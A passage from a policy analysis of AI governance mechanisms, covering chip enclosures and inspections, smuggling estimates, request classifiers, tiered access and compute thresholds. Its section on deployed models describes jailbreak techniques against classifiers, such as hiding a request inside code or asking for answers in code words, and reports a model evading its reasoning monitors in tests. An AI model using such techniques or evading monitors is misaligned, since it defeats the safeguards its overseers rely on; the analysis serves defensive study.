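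Designers can also combine an enclosure with antifuses scattered across the chip. A break-in could then trigger damage all over the chip, so an intruder couldn't save it by protecting a single spot. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting a small enclosure around the chip inside a larger one, which would make it harder to get precision tools into place. O'Gara and colleagues would have separate defences monitor and trigger one another, so that an attacker could not study and defeat them one at a time. They would also vary the design from chip to chip, and Petrie would vary it within each chip.

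If only one is possible, the enclosure seems the better choice for verifying a treaty, where foreign auditors have to trust the device and most of the chips already exist. The blocks suit export licensing better because the exporting government can require them in new chips, and a smuggler would have to disable them chip by chip.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

O'Gara and colleagues call something tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could tamper with it, given that attacker's abilities and budget. If Petrie and Aarne are right about what states can do, no known enclosure meets that definition against a state. Ansari's lower standard for states requires only that tampering leave traces.

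Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification, where other parties need to detect cheating and can respond to it. It is not enough for a restraint meant to bind an owner in the future. An adversary who doesn't mind being detected would break the seals and keep using the chip, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the adversary could remove the restraint.

Late detection is a problem even when the cheating is covert. A large training run can finish within a month, so an annual inspection might find the broken seals 11 months too late. Petrie and Aarne mention a quicker check, in which each chip regularly reports that its enclosure is intact and someone investigates any chip that stops reporting. This would shorten the delay, as long as the intruder could not extract the key and keep sending the reports.

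Petrie and Aarne support their case with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made cheating harder through impromptu inspections. It is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear safeguards are a better example, because their inspectors do use seals and cameras. Some Cold War seals could be broken, but an owner would find it much harder to replace the seals on most of a data centre unnoticed.

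### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms rates each one on a four-point scale. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
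| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip operation counters, proof of training, flexHEG, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic control of training runs, bandwidth limits built into chips |

Ansari also rated how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation. Domestic regulators can do a good deal with existing tools because they can give orders to cloud companies. A treaty body can't count on those companies to cooperate, and many of the mechanisms it would need most are in the bottom half of the table. The main exception is physical inspection, which is ready and central to a treaty. Power monitoring is also ready for rough checks.

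The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret government or company projects may be further along. In 2024 the flexHEG team was building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. According to Ansari, nobody has yet tested flexHEG or the embedded off-switches against physical attack.

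Ansari uses an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work had begun when the review appeared in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can require them only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects this leverage to fade between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they leave little time for delay. Ansari still advises governments to fund the research before passing laws that assume the hardware exists.

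A tamper-evident enclosure could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. They estimate that developing a complete flexHEG system, including the guarantee processor and its software, would cost $10 million to $100 million.

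## Inspection and the odds of being caught

A broken seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. Inspectors could hardly examine every chip in a data centre that holds 100,000, but they can check a random sample. An owner has to alter many chips to gain much from tampering, so even a fairly small sample will probably include one of them.

### Checking a sample

Suppose an owner has altered a share *f* of the chips. A chip that inspectors pick at random is unaltered with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* randomly picked chips are all unaltered with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

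1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, an inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one altered chip. The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 30,000.

Cheating on a smaller scale is harder to find. A 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip takes roughly 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of chips altered, or 3,000 checks if the owner has altered one chip in 1,000. In a building with 100,000 chips, the 100 altered chips would need almost eight years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Missing them is acceptable if the regulator is worried about large training runs, but not if it is worried about somebody running a stolen model on a few machines.

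Inspectors can also make up for imperfect seals by checking more chips, as long as their mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose the owner's technicians can repair seals so well that inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine. The share of chips that inspectors can detect as altered falls from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of finding at least one is then 78% with 300 checks, but 600 checks bring it back to 95%. More checks won't help if the technicians have a method that fools the inspectors every time.

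The calculation also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and choose from it at random. An owner who learned the selection a day early could move unaltered chips into the racks due for inspection. Chips missing from the list can't be sampled, so an owner could pass every inspection while using unlisted chips to break the rules in another building.

### How nuclear inspectors work

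The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since 1962 to check that states do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), operators first declare how much material they hold, and inspectors then measure a random sample of items and compare the results with the declared figures.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. For example, a seal that ties a container of spent fuel to something immovable saves inspectors from lifting the container to look underneath. Unattended instruments send the agency signed data, including data on their own condition, so the agency can notice a fault or tampering in time to respond. Where a state's arrangements allow it, inspectors also make random visits at short notice, which leaves an operator little time to hide anything.

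The agency's long-standing goals specify how much missing material inspectors should be able to notice, and how quickly. The amount is a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which is set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit reflects how long a state would take to turn the material into a weapon, and is about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency now also adjusts the frequency and intensity of its checks to each state.

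A regulator could set goals for chips in the same way. Ten thousand H100s can reach the EU's threshold in about 29 days, so a regulator who wanted to prevent secret runs of that size would have to notice 10,000 missing chips in less than a month.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they can be counted exactly and a shortfall of even one is real. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids that nobody can measure exactly, so a thief can hide a small loss in the measurement error without falsifying the records. But a chip owner could write off working chips as broken and sell them, just as a nuclear operator can disguise a loss by recording false discards. Inspectors would need to see the chips reported broken before removing them from the list.

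Computing also leaves less evidence behind. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that can show what a plant has handled. A forbidden training run leaves no such residue, so inspectors would depend on logs or on finding the model itself. Nuclear inspectors can also use a research reactor's heat to estimate whether it could have made undeclared plutonium, but a data centre's power use is the same for a permitted run and a forbidden one of similar size.

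Politics is a more serious obstacle to copying nuclear safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, which cover selected facilities. Two of those states are the United States and China, whose companies lead AI development. So although nuclear safeguards are a good model for inspecting countries that have given up a technology, they are a poor one for two rivals that are both still building it.

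The IAEA used to concentrate on material at declared sites, so inspectors could miss material that a state left off its list. Around 1991 the agency learned that some states had undeclared material in undeclared places. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

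### The chips that paperwork misses

Export paperwork records where a buyer promised to use a chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power ended up in China in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

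Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations reported as diverted from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion becomes public, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sold and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, which gave 700,000. Epoch ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and combined the results, giving more weight to the estimate based on documented cases.

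The wide range is justified because two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. One case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the Singapore company Megaspeed. Epoch based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar, but they are weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on the same work. Even 290,000 chips would fill 29 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

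In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the company that ordered the servers could not have stored or used so many, and that the defendants staged non-working dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors therefore have to check that the machines work as well as count them. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is visible only when the two figures are compared. It does not prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

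A chip registry would make such comparisons routine. Ansari describes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced chips in 2023, so officials could register new chips at the source. The identity could come from a physical unclonable function, which would stop a smuggler from copying a registered chip's number onto another chip, although this needs more research. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. That would help governments that distrust one another, but it wouldn't ensure that entries were accurate when they were made.

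According to Ansari, analysts can already search customs data for trade routes that suggest smuggling. Chips already in use would be harder to register. Officials could reconstruct many sales from Nvidia's records, but the current owners of the chips that matter most will not come forward.

### Visits, video and destructive tests

Someone still has to check that the chips listed in the register are in the racks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers site inspections effective but so labour-intensive that officials should reserve them for high-risk exports. A video tour, in which an auditor tells the owner where to point the camera, costs less, but the owner can stage the scene or generate false footage with AI. The institute suggests using delay-based location checks first and sending an auditor, by video or in person, when something looks wrong. Location checks don't work during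 shipping and storage, before the chips are switched on. Seals on the crates might cover that gap, since some states already let nuclear operators attach the IAEA's electronic seals to shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to make these visits. The institute blames a small budget and outdated technology, and thinks even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be too little. Exporters can inspect their own customers, but they profit from the sales. When a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, its size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to a news report that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch still counts William's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. The institute also suggests that the bureau accredit independent auditors, but no such scheme exists yet.

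Some alterations can't be seen from outside the chip. To look for them, a laboratory can grind the chip down layer by layer and photograph its circuits, which destroys it. The Supermicro allegations imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, including its share of the server, so dissecting 300 chips would cost about $9 million in hardware. That is 0.3% of the value of a fleet of 100,000 chips, and somebody would have to compensate the owner.

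Sampling is especially efficient against a backdoor inserted at the factory. Every chip in the batch would contain it, so *f* is 100% and testing one chip is enough, provided the laboratory can recognise the backdoor among billions of transistors. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest, which they do not consider feasible yet, includes destructive tests, short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring.

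### When cheating stops paying

Inspection deters a smuggler who expects to lose more by being caught than to gain by cheating. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain, the condition is:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Any profit that a court confiscates counts as part of *L*. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million, a mark-up at the low end of what Epoch considers possible. The gain is $50 million before expenses. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. If inspections raised the chance to 95%, a penalty of about $53 million would be enough.

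Epoch's 25% is an assumption about the share of diversion that is detected, not the chance that a given smuggler is punished. If only half of detected smugglers were punished, the necessary penalty would double to $400 million, which may be more than a front company owns. Prison can deter the company's managers, but only if they can be brought before a court. Raising the odds of detection is therefore often more practical than raising the fine.

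The condition is less useful when applied to governments, whose gain from a secret AI project has no market price. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and claims only that it should increase with the agency's ability to detect cheating.

### Rewards for insiders

Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, but the people who pack, ship and install those chips know where they are. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have the Bureau of Industry and Security pay these people to report violations. The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*.

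The Senate bill would give informants 10–30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to a successful case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million fine. The bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported a violation. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would pay informants only when the fine exceeds $1 million, but non-US citizens would be eligible. Their eligibility matters because much of the alleged diversion runs through Southeast Asia.

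The sampling formula shows roughly why this could work. If 30 people know about a scheme and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The true figure is probably lower, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fears. The reward comes out of fines the government collects, so it is worth little if the guilty company has no money.

Chip makers are another source of information. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require them to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. However, they would be reporting their own customers and, unlike whistleblowers, would not be paid for it.

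The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the whistleblower bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June, Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* still showed the Senate bill waiting for the House. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists three chip measures as cleared for the annual defence package in December, and the whistleblower bill is not among them. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

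## Restraints on a deployed model

Licences, throttles and inspections limit the use of chips. Developers can also limit what people do with a finished model, and their options depend on who has its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. If the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, it can filter the requests customers send and the answers they receive. If users have their own copy of the weights, they can delete any filter, because it is just a program on their computers.

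Unlike a chip's owner, a customer of a served model has no hardware to attack and can only disguise requests or pretend to be someone else. But the developer that runs the filter also earns money from the service and can change the filter's threshold whenever it likes.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore add classifiers. These are separate programs, often small AI models, that score text for signs of harm and block it if the score passes a threshold.

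*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not help with. A language model then generated sample requests and answers for each item, and the researchers varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the request, and the other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. To cover a new threat, the developer rewrites the constitution and retrains the classifiers.

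Anthropic tested two versions, and the best-known results are split between them. It invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions and submitted 113 reports. None described a method that got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

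The second version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and had new thresholds. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was practical, but Sharma and colleagues did not test it in the same contest with human attackers.

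*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking computer code and have the model reassemble it, or could ask for an answer in code words, which the second classifier could not interpret because it never saw the request. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the size of the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find a trick that weakens the model less.

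Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the model's output together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The final design starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and checks all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more compute, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

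| System | Running cost, compared with the earlier design | Serious flaws found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without the probe | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

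A serious flaw here means an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new filter costs 3.5% as much as the earlier one. If the earlier filter added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

The fall in cost is impressive, but the other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, from a month of Claude traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But by their own measurement the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the difference. The evidence that the final version has fewer serious flaws is also thin. If it were as weak as the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up about four such flaws, with a 12% chance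 of turning up one or none.

Paid contests can also miss what better attackers would find. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### A thousand false alarms for ten harmful requests

A filter on requests has the same problem as a workload classifier: even a very accurate one mostly raises false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that ten of a million requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

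- Harmful requests flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is harmful, so nearly everyone the filter flags is an honest customer with a reason to complain.

Now suppose the operator loosens the threshold, so that the filter wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless requests but catches only 80% of harmful ones. It then blocks 100 harmless requests instead of 1,000, and lets through two harmful ones instead of 0.5. Because this allows 900 more harmless requests and 1.5 more harmful ones, it is worthwhile only if one harmful request does less damage than 600 mistaken refusals. That could be true if the harmful request is for help with a minor software flaw, but it is very unlikely if the request is for help with a biological weapon.

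The operator may not weigh mistaken refusals against missed misuse this way. It loses customers over mistaken refusals, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a weapon. It also hears more about mistaken refusals than about the misuse it fails to stop, because frustrated customers complain and successful attackers keep quiet.

Developers usually set thresholds by first deciding how many false alarms they will accept. Sharma and colleagues set maximum rates on public collections of test prompts, for example half a percentage point more refusals in longer conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of one such collection. This approach is practical because developers can count refusals easily and have few real attacks to learn from. But it means that the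 threshold depends on how many refusals customers will tolerate, and developers accept whatever detection rate results.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", because a jailbreak that only slightly misleads the filter then tends to unlock these requests rather than dangerous ones. Three days later, the American government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

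Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, then loosened it in August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the constitution with advice from inside and outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but gave no detection rate.

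That missing figure matters because false alarms can fall for two reasons. The classifier may have become better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones, or the operator may be tolerating more risk. An outsider can tell which only by comparing how many dangerous requests get through before and after the change.

Operators can also reduce the pressure by making each false alarm less disruptive. Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to a less capable Claude model instead of simply refusing it. A student with an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer, so the operator can use a stricter threshold.

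Hidden safeguards give attackers less to learn from, but users can't report false positives they can't see, so the developer loses the complaints that would reveal a badly set threshold. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards against its use in developing rival frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them.

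### Access by tier

A single threshold for everyone works badly in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. If security professionals account for 800 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example, an operator that can verify who they are and give them a looser filter would reduce the false alarms to 200 without changing anyone else's threshold.

OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The Blue tier is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and the Red tier is for advanced security testing. The table shows the rules on OpenAI's help page at the end of November.

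| Model | No Daybreak approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

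OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, trustworthiness and intended use, and says that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The looser filter is off until administrators turn it on for particular staff or projects. Approved organisations may not resell their access or build it into products for customers, since either would let people OpenAI has not vetted use that access.

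The tiers depend on reliable identity checks. Someone who stole a Red account, or a dishonest employee of an approved company, would face fewer refusals than an ordinary customer. If the operator can't check the relevant attribute, it has to use a cruder restriction. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreigners from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off the model for everyone.

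OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to accounts that look risky, which makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes this setting, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker programs that OpenAI had told to beat its earlier models. Those models would naturally score worse on these prompts, so the gap may overstate Astra's improvement. If the tests in the two documents followed the same method, both figures also leave out the classifiers around the model.

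A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, slows attackers who rely on trial and error. The contestants who attacked Anthropic's final system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious flaw. A single account limited to 100 requests a day would need more than five years to make that many attempts. An attacker with 200 accounts would need ten days, so a rate limit also depends on extra accounts being hard to get. Rate limits are poorly suited to honest customers who run automated agents, because these customers may need thousands of requests a day.

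### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also start with a few trusted users and widen access as they learn how the safeguards perform. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability and initially gave its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The group included the American government and companies that protect important infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name them. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident of "the right calibration".

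OpenAI would decide for itself when it had reached that point, while treating defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue. Ordinary subscribers also wanted the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" within hours of the launch and promised wider access soon. Even so, nearly three months later, Blue approval alone still did not loosen Astra's safeguards.

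Some safeguards on Astra restrain the model rather than the user. Classifiers check the reasoning and actions in every Astra session that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that these checks use significant computing power. OpenAI also expects false alarms, including in long tasks unrelated to security. A more basic problem is that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI stresses that it saw this evasion mainly when it had asked for it. But if a model can learn to mislead a monitor, the monitor may need replacing as models improve, however carefully the operator sets its threshold.

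### Safeguards inside released weights

None of these methods works once a developer publishes the weights. Users can run the model without classifiers or an account, and can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on their own examples. Any protection therefore has to be built into the weights and survive retraining.

One approach is to train the model against simulated tampering. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material, measures how much ability it gains, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied this method to both weapons knowledge and refusals, and presented its version as the first to withstand the attacks in its own tests. In later tests, attackers could often defeat such safeguards by changing the details of the retraining.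 The method prepares a model for the attacks its developer thought to simulate, but an owner can take their time trying others.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering makes the model resistant to tampering. An attacker who fine-tunes an ordinary model may only need to bring out knowledge it already has, but with a filtered model the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it. This approach seems sounder because it doesn't rely on predicting the attacker's method.

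Filtering training data also avoids much of the base-rate problem. Wrongly removing a document does not block a customer's request, so the developer can tolerate far more false alarms than in a live service. However, filtering may make the model worse at legitimate biology or chemistry. It also cannot stop users from pasting the missing material into a prompt or connecting the model to a search engine.

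Any claim that weights resist tampering needs to state how much retraining they withstood, because retraining is cheap. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. To retrain a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish retraining the model on a billion tokens in about 29 hours. So even a safeguard that survived that much retraining would require little computing from an attacker, and the main obstacles would be finding suitable data and knowing how to use it.

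The developer also can't correct the safeguard in weights that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic learned of the Amazon technique, it could retrain its classifier and protect every user at once. A developer that discovers a flaw in published weights can release a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

### Encrypted weights and who holds the key

Encryption offers a compromise, in which the user has the weights but can't read them. It relies on attestation to confirm that the weights will stay inside protected hardware. A typical system would work like this:

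1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the user, but keeps the key.
2. The user's machine starts an approved program inside an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment.
3. The enclave sends the developer an attestation of its hardware and software.
4. If the attestation is valid, the developer sends the key to the enclave over an encrypted channel.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers the user's requests without revealing the weights or the key.

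The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working demonstration of protected weights. The institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, built it with Mithril Security. The owner leases a model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The enclave reports how much the borrower uses the model and includes an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to allies in this way, while the allies kept their data private. It did not consider the demonstration ready for use, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and because the hardware was still open to some attacks.

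Whoever holds the key decides who can run the model. If the developer holds it, the borrower depends on the developer much as a chip owner depends on a licence issuer. If a regulator or a group of states held it instead, the developer could not unlock the model for a new customer on its own. That would restrain the developer only if it kept no other copy of the weights. OpenAI, for example, encrypts its stored copies of Astra. Because OpenAI also controls access to those copies, the encryption protects against thieves and careless staff but does not limit OpenAI itself.

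The key also has to be inside the enclave while the model runs, so a borrower who breaks into a single enclave can copy the unencrypted weights. Withholding the key at the next restart would then not stop the borrower from running the model.

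## Setting the threshold and correcting its drift

Whoever holds the key to a model, or signs licences for a chip, needs a rule for when to refuse. The rule usually compares a measurement with a threshold, and it can fail because the measurement is wrong or because the threshold is no longer safe. For example, a bridge might have a 10-tonne limit and a weighbridge at its entrance. If the weighbridge reads two tonnes too low, overweight lorries get across. If the bridge has rusted, a 10-tonne lorry may bring it down even though the weighbridge is accurate. Recalibrating the weighbridge corrects its readings, but a rusted bridge needs a lower limit.

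The main problem with limits on training compute is that they go out of date. Developers can count operations fairly accurately, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Tests of what a model can do measure something closer to the danger, but they measure it badly.

### Counting the operations

American thresholds are ten times the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. Executive Order 14110 also set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

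*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two ways of estimating a training run's compute. One multiplies chip-hours by the speed the chips reached, and the other assumes about six operations per active parameter for each training token. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the six-operation rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation that accounts for very long training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods' estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, because understating compute would then mean falsifying two sets of records consistently.

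The Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be over the threshold. A regulator could catch every such case by acting at a reported 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead. Honest counting errors are small enough to manage this way, but the threshold's drift is much larger.

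### How fast the threshold drifts

Suppose that a model needs *C*₀ operations to reach some dangerous ability today, and that better methods divide the compute needed by *g* every year. After *t* years, the compute needed is:

*C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about 29 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time the two-year amount takes on 10,000 H100s |
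|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2 days |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 19 hours |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 hours |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 12 minutes |

All four values of *g* come from published estimates. The lowest is the standard figure for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

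Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on a single scale, using the formula:

score = σ(*s*(*A* − *D*))

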